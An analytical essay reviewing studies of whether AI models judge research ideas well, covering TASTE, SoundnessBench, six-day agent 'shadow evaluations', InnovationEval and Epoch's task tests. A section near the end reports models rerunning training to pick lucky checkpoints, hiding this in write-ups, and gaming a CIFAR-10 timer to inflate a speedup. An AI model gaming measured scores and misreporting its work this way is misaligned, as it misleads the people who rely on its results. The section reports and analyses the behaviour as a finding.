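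In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen suggests that human forecasters often use judgement because proper analysis would take too long. An AI system can do a week's research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic, and for another it went through Vatican newsletters to work out the Pope's travel plans. If the forecaster is right, part of what looked like superforecasters' wisdom was a good substitute for reading everything, and it loses its value when AI can do that reading. The same could be true of an experienced scientist's feeling that an experiment won't work, if the reason is in a paper that nobody has time to find.

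The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, by contrast, predicted that AI would never do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because so much depends on chance that the best people are already close to the limit of what can be predicted. That would mean superforecasters were as good as they looked. But if AI systems pull well ahead in the next year or two, it will show that even the best 2% of forecasters were missing a great deal in the evidence.

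### Doctors under uncertainty

In medicine, models and experts face a harder kind of uncertainty, in which each new fact shifts the odds a little. Medical schools test how students handle it with *script concordance* questions. For example, a doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung, then learns that the patient has just taken a long flight. The student rates how much more or less likely this makes the diagnosis, from −2 to +2. There is no official right answer, so a panel of experienced doctors also answers, and students get credit according to how many of the panel agree with them. If nine doctors choose +1 and six choose +2, +1 earns a full mark, +2 earns two thirds of a mark and anything else earns nothing.

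In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Liam McCoy and colleagues put 750 such questions to ten language models. The best, OpenAI's o3, scored 68%. The models often did as well as medical students or better, but not as well as senior trainees or qualified doctors. They chose the extreme answers too often, as though each new fact settled the matter. Tetlock found much the same fault in his experts. Models have improved a great deal since o3, so the scores are out of date, but the test still shows how a model can know a lot of medicine and weigh it badly.

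But the test rewards agreement with doctors, so if the whole panel overestimates the importance of a long flight, a model that weighs it correctly loses marks. Also in 2025, Microsoft tested AI on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where the final diagnosis was known. A system built around the same o3 model could ask questions and order tests one at a time, and in its most accurate setting it got 85.5% right. Twenty-one practising doctors averaged 20%. Microsoft didn't let them consult colleagues, books or search engines, and many of the cases were far from their daily work, so the gap would be smaller in a hospital. Finding a rare disease is also a different skill from judging how much one more clue matters. Still, o3 looked worse than doctors on the test that used other doctors' judgement as the standard, and much better than them on the one with known diagnoses.

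Neither study singled out the best diagnosticians, so neither shows how much better they are than their colleagues. Meehl's successors also mostly compared formulas with ordinary professionals. Their work is strong evidence that the average expert is often a poor judge, but in forecasting, where researchers tracked accuracy for years, a small group turned out to be very good.

Keeping score this way would be much harder in research. Suppose an ordinary scientist picks a worthwhile project half the time and a gifted one 60% of the time. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence would take nearly 200 projects, about five times as many as a scientist who starts one a year finishes in a career. The gifted scientist would have a real and valuable advantage that nobody could confirm from her record alone.

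## Can models tell good research ideas from bad ones?

Scientists finish too few projects for us to judge their taste by the results, so most tests of research taste compare a model's choices with people's. The most direct is TASTE, a benchmark Anthropic published in August 2026, on which Claude Fable 5 scored 60% and human researchers an estimated 77%. Baig and colleagues built it because they think AI may have to do some AI safety research, which requires judging which proposals are worth months of effort. Both percentages depend heavily on how they chose the pairs to compare.

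### From 135 proposals to 92 pairs

They started from 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for a four-month fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 read each one and worked out questions that might have led to it, such as why defences that do well in tests fail against real attacks. It then wrote 80 new proposals for each question. Several rounds of filtering, with some human guidance, cut these to three per question, leaving 135 proposals on 45 questions.

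Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, judged the proposals. For each question, four of the ten, working alone, each scored the three proposals and recorded their confidence. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The two pairs didn't talk to each other, so Baig and colleagues could check one pair's verdicts against the other's.

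Before the discussions, researchers from different pairs agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose only where a researcher still felt strongly confident after the discussion, to 68%. Counting only proposals at least two points apart on the five-point scale raised it to 83%, but left just 18 comparisons. To get more comparisons, Baig and colleagues also paired proposals written for different questions, which gave 166 pairs. One proposal appeared in 40 of these, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs.

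They also recorded the discussions and had Fable 5 sort the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work. Talking can correct these mistakes, but it may not resolve the disagreements where the researchers expected different experimental results (23%) or weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently (21%).

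The filtering made the labels more reliable, but it also removed the close calls, and choosing between close options is a large part of what people mean by taste. The researchers whose scores set the labels also gave only eight of the 50 proposals a four or a five, where five means as good as an idea from an experienced full-time researcher. Most pairs therefore test whether a judge can tell a weak proposal from a passable one. If top experts are mainly better at telling a good idea from an outstanding one, TASTE would miss most of their advantage. The labels also mostly reflect two researchers' taste, since one supplied 38 of the 92 and the other supplied 27.

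### What the models got wrong

Of the 19 models tested, Fable 5 scored highest, followed by Kimi K3 with 59% and Grok 4.5 with 58%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are among the strongest models at other work, but they scored 51% and 48%, below the 56% of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and older model. Either being strong at other work doesn't make a model good at this task, or the test is too small to rank the models. If 19 people guessed on all 92 pairs, the best score would average about 60%.

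The headline score is therefore poor evidence that Fable 5 has any taste in research proposals, but two other results suggest it has some. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it spent more effort on reasoning, and it gained as much when it scored proposals one at a time. On the 74 pairs of proposals written for different questions, it scored 69% when it could see the questions. Someone guessing would do that well about once in a thousand attempts. This was the best of 38 such scores, two for each model, but luck is still unlikely to explain it.

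On the 18 pairs written for the same question, Fable 5 scored 31%, worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, even though their instructions said that all the proposals answered it well enough. The models based 42% of their written justifications on this when both proposals shared a question, compared with 5% otherwise. Hiding the question raised five leading models' accuracy on these 18 pairs by 17 percentage points on average. Training models to do what people ask may have caused this bias.

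Many models were also inconsistent. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed Qwen3.7-Max's probability by 25 percentage points on average, though asking again in the same order changed it by 16. Fable 5's probability changed by about four points in both cases. The scores average over both orders, which removes any direct advantage for the proposal shown first, but the models most sensitive to order also tended to be less accurate. The wording of the task also affected scores. Opus 5 scored 51% when asked to predict a particular researcher's verdict and 62% when asked for its own.

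Baig and colleagues found that five models could recognise novelty, a quality that the researchers valued in proposals, but didn't use it when choosing between them. The models rated which proposal in each pair was more important, more feasible and more novel, and Baig and colleagues compared these ratings with the choices that the models and the researchers had made. The models' choices closely followed their own ratings of importance (correlations of 0.56 to 0.83), but those ratings barely predicted what the researchers preferred (0.07 to 0.23). The models' ratings of novelty predicted the researchers' preferences better (0.36 to 0.51), yet had almost no connection with the models' own choices.

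Showing models examples of the researchers' scores and comments had mixed results. Kimi K3 rose from 59% to 66%, but Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The models often turned the examples into crude rules, such as that one researcher disliked projects built on artificial data.

### What 77% and 60% imply

The scores measure agreement with a researcher, who may be wrong. If one proposal in each pair really is better, we can estimate how often researchers and models are right. Suppose each researcher picks the better proposal with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 0.77 gives a p of about 0.87. A model that is right with probability q agrees with a researcher with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), so an agreement rate of 0.60 gives a q of about 0.64.

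On these assumptions, the model misjudges about 36% of the pairs and a researcher about 13%. The gap grows from 17 percentage points to 23 because mistakes in the labels pull every judge's score towards 50%. The table applies the same calculation to other sets of comparisons that Baig and colleagues report.

| Comparisons | Researchers agree | Implied accuracy of a researcher | Fable 5 agrees | Implied accuracy of Fable 5 |
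|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, before discussion | 53% | 62% | Not reported | Unknown |
| Same question, confident after discussion | 68% | 80% | Not reported | Unknown |
| The 92 pairs in TASTE | 77% | 87% | 60% | 64% |
| The 52 pairs without the four most repeated proposals | 70% | 82% | 62% | 69% |

A researcher would be right about 62% of the time on the unfiltered comparisons, which is close to Fable 5's accuracy on the much clearer pairs in the benchmark. Fable 5 might also do worse on unfiltered pairs, so TASTE can't show whether researchers judge ordinary, close decisions better than Fable 5 does.

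The calculation also treats the researchers as equally good, but the labels come from people who felt confident after a discussion, while the scores used to check them come from people with any level of confidence. If the labels were always right, 77% and 60% would be the true accuracies. Baig and colleagues drew each proposal's score separately from the researchers who had read it, because for many pairs no suitable researcher had scored both proposals. The 77% is therefore not any particular person's score. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%, according to their summary of the work.

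A shared bias would distort the calculation more. Suppose that in a fifth of the pairs, every researcher prefers the worse proposal because it is more fashionable. They always agree on those pairs, so they need to agree on only 71% of the others to reach 77% overall. Each of them would then be right about 83% of the time on the other pairs, but only 66% overall. A model with perfect judgement would also score 66% on the benchmark, because about a third of the labels would be wrong, and it would look worse than the researchers, who agree with each other 77% of the time.

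If neither proposal is really better and researchers simply want different things from a project, the calculation is meaningless and 77% only measures how common a preference is. Some comparisons have a right answer, such as which of two methods will score higher on a set of tests. On such questions, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) reports that a specially trained system beat human experts, while OpenAI's o3 without that training did no better than guessing.

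Sampling error in the scores makes these estimates uncertain too. Fable 5's score is uncertain by ten points either way, so its implied accuracy could be between 50% and 77%. The researchers' 77% comes from the 85 pairs that weren't ties, and has an interval from about 68% to 86%. The gap is probably real, but it could be as small as four points or as large as 30. Even these ranges are too narrow, because the pairs reuse the same 50 proposals and so aren't independent. On the 52 pairs without the most repeated proposals, the gap is eight points, which could be due to chance.

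### Approving nearly everything

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can judge if a proposal is good enough to run at all, which pairwise comparisons don't measure. They removed the results from 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine learning conference, leaving the hypothesis and the planned experiments. They then asked 12 models whether the experiments could properly test the hypothesis. The conference's reviewers had given 458 of the papers low marks for soundness.

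The models approved 74% of those 458 and 92% of the sound ones. If a laboratory had 50 sound proposals and 50 unsound ones, a model with these error rates would approve 46 of the sound and 37 of the unsound. Unsound proposals would make up 45% of those approved, down only slightly from 50% of those submitted.

Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject any proposal that wasn't clearly strong. The models now approved only 20% of the unsound proposals, but also only 36% of the sound ones, and GPT-5.4 rejected all 1,099. With sound and unsound proposals weighted equally, the models' average accuracy was 59% under the ordinary instructions and 58% under the strict ones, where guessing gives 50%. The strict instructions made the models approve fewer proposals but didn't make them better at telling sound ones from unsound ones. Two models did better than the rest, GPT-5.4 with about 70% under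 the ordinary instructions and Claude Opus 4.6 with about 69% under the strict ones.

These labels came from reviewers who had read the whole papers. A plan can look reasonable until the results expose a problem, and a model shouldn't be blamed for missing that. Peer reviewers are also unreliable, though Ho and colleagues kept only papers whose reviewers gave similar marks for soundness. To check the labels, they had 12 machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers considered unsound, so the bias towards approval remained. All 12 models are older than Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which may be stricter or more accurate.

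### Resembling people or having good ideas

A model can agree with researchers because it shares their good judgement or because it shares their habits. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) shows how hard it is to tell which. Trehan and Chopra gave eight models a summary of a recent machine learning paper and two directions for the next project, one recommended by the paper's own authors and one from a similar paper. Each model saw 80 pairs in both orders and picked the authors' direction both times in 45% to 67.5% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

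Ten people judged some of the same pairs and picked the authors' direction 61% of the time, but they saw each pair in only one order. A model whose choice changes with the order picks the authors' direction in one of the two orders, so scoring models on a single order is easier and counts half of their inconsistent choices as agreement. Scored this way, the models agree with the authors between about 54% and 76% of the time, and the best of them about 75%. By this measure, some models have better taste than the people did.

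But always picking the direction whose text was more similar to the summary, which requires no taste, would have beaten everyone. That rule picks the authors' direction in 64 of the 80 pairs, or 80%. This isn't surprising, since people describe their plans in the same terms as their results. Trehan and Chopra don't treat the authors' direction as the correct answer, and there is little reason to, since scientists may list some ideas because they are promising and others because a referee asked for them.

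When models consistently preferred the direction the authors had not chosen, they most often picked a new method over better tools or data. They kept at least two thirds of these preferences when Trehan and Chopra reworded the task. We don't know whether the preferences were bad, because nobody has carried out both projects in each pair.

Zhong and colleagues tested models against what researchers went on to publish rather than what they recommended. Six models read the literature in four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. A judging model then split the idea in each 2026 paper into five parts, including the problem, the approach and the research plan, and checked which parts matched the proposals. Matches on parts that papers rarely share counted for more. On this measure, the proposals matched the 2026 papers only 18% as well as the papers matched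 one another.

The human level is low. By the same weighted measure, the average paper shared about 12% of its idea with other papers, so the models matched about 2%. Even a brilliant scientist might score badly, because the best idea of the year may be one that nobody else had.

Zhong and colleagues therefore had 11 reviewers rate 96 AI proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. The papers averaged 49 out of 100 overall and the AI proposals 39, with the widest gap on expected chance of success. Across these models, matching more human ideas did not predict better proposals. Llama 4 Scout matched the most but had the lowest overall rating, 22.5, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched fewer than almost any other model and was rated 47, nearly as high as the papers.

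Zhong and colleagues still conclude that AI proposals without a human counterpart are mostly weaker ideas rather than opportunities people have overlooked. Reviewers gave these proposals 47 out of 100 for expected success, against 54 for AI proposals that matched a paper, but the two groups' overall ratings differed by only about one point. With 48 proposals in each group, this is weak evidence. The reviewers also correctly labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, so they may have marked some down for that reason. The human papers had an advantage too, because they came from projects that had already worked well enough to write up. None of the six models was among the strongest available, so we can't infer much from the study about what the best models can do.

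One of their examples suggests that choosing between ideas may be a larger problem than having them. A 2026 paper described a way to help an AI model adapt to new surroundings by adjusting a small part of its neural network. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash was given the same problem, one of its proposals left the network unchanged and had it look up stored examples, but another was almost the same as the paper's idea. DeepSeek-V4-Flash could produce the idea, but it would also have needed to recognise which of its proposals to pursue.

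In December 2025 Baig and colleagues tried a more realistic blind test. They had an AI system write 40 proposals, picked the two they liked best, lightly edited their style, and entered them in a real selection meeting for a research fellowship. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last. Nobody noticed that an AI had written them. Finishing 37th is respectable against professional researchers, but because people chose the two proposals from the 40, the test is better evidence of how AI ideas perform after humans filter them than of the AI's own taste.

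Kanke had models rank five experiments they had proposed themselves. Their first choice matched the AI auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the models tended to write down the most obvious experiment first, and in 47% of cases they ranked the first one they had written at the top. The auditors also ranked obvious experiments higher, along with those that came out as predicted. The match may therefore be partly because both the models and the auditors ranked safe experiments higher. Kanke has no human choices for comparison, so the result shows only how often the models agree with other AI models.

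The forecasts in the same study are a better test, because the experiments showed whether they were right. The models had a Brier score of 0.192, better than the 0.240 from predicting the usual success rate every time. However, a fresh copy of the same model that had read only the paper and the five short plans did about as well. The model that designed the experiments had also searched the literature and read the paper's code, but this didn't measurably improve its predictions. An experienced researcher who had done the same reading would expect to know more than a newcomer about which experiments would work.

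### Better next steps in real research

A comparison in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* seems to contradict all this. It used real sessions from early 2026 in which Anthropic's researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that didn't help, showed several models the work up to that point, and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

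The way Anthropic chose the moments explains much of this. If you collected a chess player's worst moves and asked someone of equal strength what they would have played, the second player would look much stronger. Anthropic acknowledges that its test isn't a fair comparison of model and human judgement. In a footnote, it reports that in 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions beat that move only about 20% of the time.

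Those two figures allow a rough estimate of how often a model would win overall. If a share d of a researcher's decisions are detours, the model wins 64% of those and about 20% of the rest, or 0.64d + 0.20(1 − d). If one decision in ten is a detour, the model wins about 24% of the time. To win half the time, it would need d to be about 68%. The 20% is for the tested models in general, so Mythos Preview may do a little better, and some decisions will be neither clear detours nor strong moves. Even so, the model would be the better guide overall only if most of the researcher's decisions were detours.

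The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because both models were tested on the same moments and neither had a special advantage. With 129 moments, each figure is uncertain by about eight or nine percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is unclear. The judge was also a copy of Claude, so it may have favoured Claude's suggestions. The footnote gives some evidence against this, because a judge that always favoured Claude wouldn't have sided with the researchers so often on their strong moves.

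The results also differ because the tests involve different decisions. A researcher working out why a program crashed has error messages and earlier attempts to work from, and the next test may take only minutes. Someone comparing two research proposals has a few hundred words about each and may wait months to learn whether either would have worked. The model in Anthropic's test could also suggest any next step, while in TASTE it had to choose between two proposals written by another model. A model could therefore be good at working out what to do next but poor at ranking finished proposals.

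This explanation also fits the success of Opus 5.5 on Jaffe and Sherburn's quickly scored problems. On the same problems, Fable 5.1, a close relative of the best model on TASTE, was on average 1.7 times as efficient as the best human attempts, although the 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 3.8, so it is consistent with no advantage. On such tasks, a model that starts with a poor idea soon gets a bad score and can try something else. A team that chooses the wrong proposal, however, may lose several months before anyone finds out.

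## Does weaker judgement hold models back in open-ended work?

Choosing between two written proposals takes minutes, but carrying out a project takes weeks of decisions, such as which idea to test first, how far to trust a failed experiment and when to start again. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, left AI agents to make such decisions by themselves for six days. They gave agents a central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, and the researchers who had written the papers then reviewed the agents' work. Kirgis and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation* because the agent works on the same question as the original study without seeing it. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers, unlike most conference reviewers, have already spent months on the question.

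### Two rejected papers

One question was how to describe and control the *personas*, or characters, that a language model can adopt. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model learned from, a problem called *distribution shift*, in models that make predictions from tables of numbers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had its own computer, full web access, $3,000 to spend on the model, and a separate budget for GPUs, the chips that train and run neural networks. The original researchers wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set budgets they thought would be enough.

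The reviewers scored the papers as they would for a conference, from 1 for a strong reject to 6 for a strong accept. The personas paper got a 2 and the paper on distribution shift got a 1. Neither was close to being accepted at NeurIPS, though it rejects most human submissions too. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed the distribution shift paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no signal could work.

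The agents did much of the job well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their computing set-up when it broke. When Kirgis and colleagues surveyed their collaborators beforehand, nine of the 11 who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The personas agent even made a small discovery. Training a model on harmful answers can make it misbehave in unrelated situations, but the agent found that training only on the style of such answers didn't have this effect.

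### Dropping good ideas too soon

The agents went wrong after they had their first ideas. The distribution-shift agent tested six approaches in small experiments, mostly on data it had altered artificially, and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then argued that the detector it was supposed to build couldn't exist, and spent the rest of its time on a paper about that negative result. The personas agent had planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours. The first method gave some basic positive results, so the agent ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. Within ten hours both agents had given up their most ambitious aims, and neither changed direction again.

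Small experiments make it easy to discard a good idea. Suppose two of six ideas work, but a quick test detects a working idea only 30% of the time. An agent that tests each idea once and drops every one that fails will discard both good ideas about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). An experienced researcher would know that a failed small test is weak evidence, and would run a larger one on the most important idea. But nobody has shown that the agents' rejected ideas would have worked, and the original researchers may have dropped similar ideas for good reasons.

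In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, Owen and Bye (2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*) asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a technique for improving a language model after pretraining. They gave each model 3,000 GPU-hours, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. They then compared the models' improvements with those from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a good technique that people had recently published but neither model had seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

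Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but 15% in Epoch's summary. The figures differ mainly because Sol's technique made training much slower. In an invented example, if the existing method scored 50 after ten hours of training and SDPO scored 60, Sol's technique would have 15% of the gain if it scored 51.5 after ten hours, and 35% if it reached 53.5 at the end of a longer run. The lower figure also excludes changes that the task did not allow. It is fairer because a laboratory has to pay for the extra training time. Even the 15% seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol copied.

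Newer models, whose training data probably included material on SDPO, came out before Owen and Bye had finished. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several failed experiments. Since SDPO does work, this is a clear case of an agent dropping a good direction on poor evidence. Its implementation may have contained a mistake, in which case the initial failure was one of engineering rather than judgement. But someone who knew the method had worked for others would normally look for the mistake before giving up.

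GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5 also fell short, even when Owen and Bye gave it the text of the paper. Having the right idea was not enough, so poor taste can explain only part of the models' results. SDPO is also a demanding standard, because Owen and Bye chose it after it had succeeded. Another human team with 3,000 GPU-hours might not have found anything as good. Results on a single technique also don't show how models would do on others.

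Agents were also far behind the best people on a broader set of problems. *MLRC-Bench* (April 2025) tested them on seven machine learning research competitions, and the best agent closed 9.3% of the gap between a basic solution and the top human entry. That figure is now out of date, and the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with InnovationEval's 15%.

### A record that fell to a borrowed idea

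Models can also find a good new idea and recognise it, at least when they can test it quickly. Programmers compete to train a network to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures, in the shortest time. The record on one standard chip was 1.98 seconds when researchers asked three models to beat it. Fable 5 cut it by 7.6%, to 1.83 seconds. It began training on pictures shrunk from 32 by 32 pixels to 24 by 24, and switched to full size towards the end. The network needs slightly more training steps because smaller pictures contain less detail, but the early steps are much faster. People had used this trick for years on larger pictures, but it didn't appear in any of the public CIFAR-10 records.

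Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both thought of the same trick but never tried it. Opus 4.8 listed it as a possible improvement, then wrongly recalled that a known solution already used it. Fable 5 used some form of it in four of its five runs. The older models had the idea but didn't see that it was worth testing, even though each training run took only a couple of seconds. Opus 4.8 was also the model in the shadow evaluations, so a newer model might have kept more of its good ideas there.

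The achievement was modest, because the previous record had already cut the time by about 22% and Fable 5 borrowed its idea from a neighbouring problem. But people make many useful discoveries by borrowing, and they still have to notice which technique will carry over. As with the mathematics results of 2026, the model could check its choice against a quick and reliable score. The personas agent had no comparable way to find out that it had picked the wrong method after five hours.

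### Answering criticism and explaining away failure

The agents in the shadow evaluations could get criticism at any time. A separate copy of the model, shown only the paper, reviewed each draft like a conference referee, and the agents could also use three outside AI reviewing tools. In 15 rounds the internal reviewer never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the human reviewers later named, including the one Nguyen thought most serious, which was that failing with six hand-designed statistics didn't prove that a detector was impossible.

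The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. One draft ended up with what its AI reviewer called "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers". David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who helped review the personas paper, noticed that each time the agent discarded a hypothesis, its next one was narrower and less interesting. Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

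The reviews gave the agents the most important criticisms, so missing information can't explain this. But the reviews also listed many minor criticisms, and the agents treated them all as about equally serious. A good supervisor would have told a student to ignore the minor ones and either find better data or change the question.

If the AI reviewers were reliable, developers could use their verdicts to train models to do better research. But both papers deserved rejection, so we can't tell whether the reviewers would have accepted a good one. In Ho and colleagues' test, strict instructions had made one model reject every proposal, sound or not. *MLRC-Bench* gives another reason for caution, because the solutions an AI judge considered most innovative weren't the ones that performed best.

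When agents had a score to raise, they dealt with failure in other ways. In InnovationEval, Fable 5 and Sol both repeated nearly the same training many times and kept the best result. Picking the luckiest run can make a useless method appear to work. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own at all. Both write-ups described the techniques in detail without making clear that the techniques had little effect or came from earlier work.

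Fable 5 behaved similarly on CIFAR-10. It moved some of the work outside the timed period, paused for a minute to let the chip cool, and resubmitted programs to try to get a faster machine. The measured improvement, including these tricks, was 22%. People had to inspect the program to find that only 7.6% was real.

Fable 5 seems to have known what it was doing, even though this behaviour looks like poor judgement. In its notes on CIFAR-10, it used the word "genuine" only for changes that really made training faster. It understood the variation between runs and took advantage of it, whereas the strongest experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's test measured that variation so that they could ignore it. The more likely cause is training that rewards high scores however the model gets them. The shadow evaluations offered no such score, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind.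 Those agents started with attractive claims but dropped them when the results didn't support them.

This distinction affects how long the problem will last, because a developer could reduce cheating by changing the rewards, without teaching the model anything about which ideas are good. Until developers do that, someone with good judgement has to check every result, so the model saves less of an expert's time than you would expect from how much it produces.

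### Poor persistence or a flawed test?

The agents might have done better if they had kept working. Both agents running on Opus 4.8 spent less than half of their $3,000, although they could see how much was left and their instructions encouraged them to use it. One declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned about time from human writing. An agent could revise a paper dozens of times in the day a person might need to revise it once.

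But a more persistent agent had similar problems. Kirgis and colleagues gave the distribution-shift question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's software for running agents, and set it to restart whenever it stopped early. Sol used up its $3,000 in just over two days. It spent most of the money moving between hypotheses, leaving only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. It did use data with real changes, which was an improvement, but its experiments were still too small and it contributed nothing new. Since Sol spent its budget too fast after Opus 4.8 had spent too little, poor planning seems to have been more of a problem than lack of effort.

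Lost memory is another possible cause. A bug in OpenClaw, the software that ran Opus 4.8, forced the distribution-shift agent to restart 14 times and the personas agent five times, each time from its files and a short summary. The two papers were about equally bad, which suggests that the restarts didn't matter much, though two runs are too few to rule out an effect. Over longer stretches the agents also forgot instructions such as the page limit, which both exceeded. That would have got the papers rejected without a review. Better notes might not solve the problem. Kirgis and colleagues mention an Epoch test in which leading models wrote down lessons from a complex board game but hadn't improved after 30 attempts.

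The test's design may have made the agents look worse than they are. It required a paper, so an agent couldn't report that it had found nothing worth publishing. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the question in their own way, with far more time and computing power. Nobody gave human researchers the same question and six days, and some of them would also have come back with a weak negative result.

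Two papers are also a very small sample. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who were on the team, have publicly doubted that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. In their essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), they acknowledge that this view could influence how they do the research, and say they want people who disagree with them on the core team next time. A reader replied that budgeting time and deciding when to stop may depend as much on the software around the model as on the model itself. The rerun in Codex partly addresses this objection, but Kirgis and colleagues put less work into adapting that software. They also couldn't test Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in advanced AI research. If the same limits applied in InnovationEval, they may have contributed to Fable 5's poor result there.

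The team disagrees about the cause. Some members think the agents lacked creativity, while others think they settled on a conclusion early and couldn't abandon it. A developer could test the second explanation fairly easily by having software start a fresh copy of the model every day, with no knowledge of the failed attempts, and ask it to propose a new approach. The agents could already start such copies but rarely used them to begin again. If the papers improved a great deal, the original agents had been stuck rather than short of ideas. If the fresh copies dropped their ideas just as quickly, the weakness would be in how the model judges evidence.

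### Work that a colleague would accept

Small mistakes can build up over six days, but models also make poor decisions on shorter tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics. They graded the results by the standards they use for employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision.

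In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them so few tokens that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A careful researcher would first have suspected the experiment's design. GPT-6 Astra had all the information it needed to do the same, so missing context is a poor explanation for its mistake.

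The same goes for a chart that Fable 5.1 designed. The model had many examples of Epoch's style to learn from, but it crammed in so much information that the chart was hard to read. An Epoch designer made a clean, simple one for the same assignment. Missing context could matter more for planning research, because employees know what their colleagues have already tried and what their readers care about. Epoch's staff also set the standard, so a model with good but different taste would lose marks.

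Hong repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, however, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes the other faults harder to fix because a model that overrates its first attempt is less likely to revise it.

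A model that scores 82% can still produce work that almost always needs correcting. Suppose a task has ten independent requirements, and the model has the same chance of meeting each one. With a 65% chance on each, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time. With 82%, it would do so about 14% of the time, and with 95%, about 60%. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows why better scores may save an employer little work for a while and then a lot. Epoch has already dropped one simple chart task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

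Maintainers of shared software projects make a similar decision when someone offers a change. They may reject working code because it is hard to read, duplicates existing code or solves a problem nobody has. In October 2026 the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, which grades AI-written changes on whether a maintainer would accept them. In Anthropic's comparison the following month, Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1%. Maintainers also reject plenty of human work, so this score alone doesn't show how far the model is from an expert. To measure that, we would need to know how often maintainers accept changes from the best human programmers on the same projects.

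Zvi Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI also used FrontierCode 2.0 to promote GPT-6.2 Astra. He thinks Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. He also finds that it does extremely hard tasks well when people set them up to require no wisdom. An expert who sets up a task this way is still supplying much of the judgement.

### What happens inside OpenAI

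Researchers at AI companies can choose which tasks to give to agents, and step in when something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that under this arrangement in its own laboratories, agents completed an estimated 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March 2026, and 46% by October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks also changed. Researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate, in which case some of the improvement is due to human judgement.

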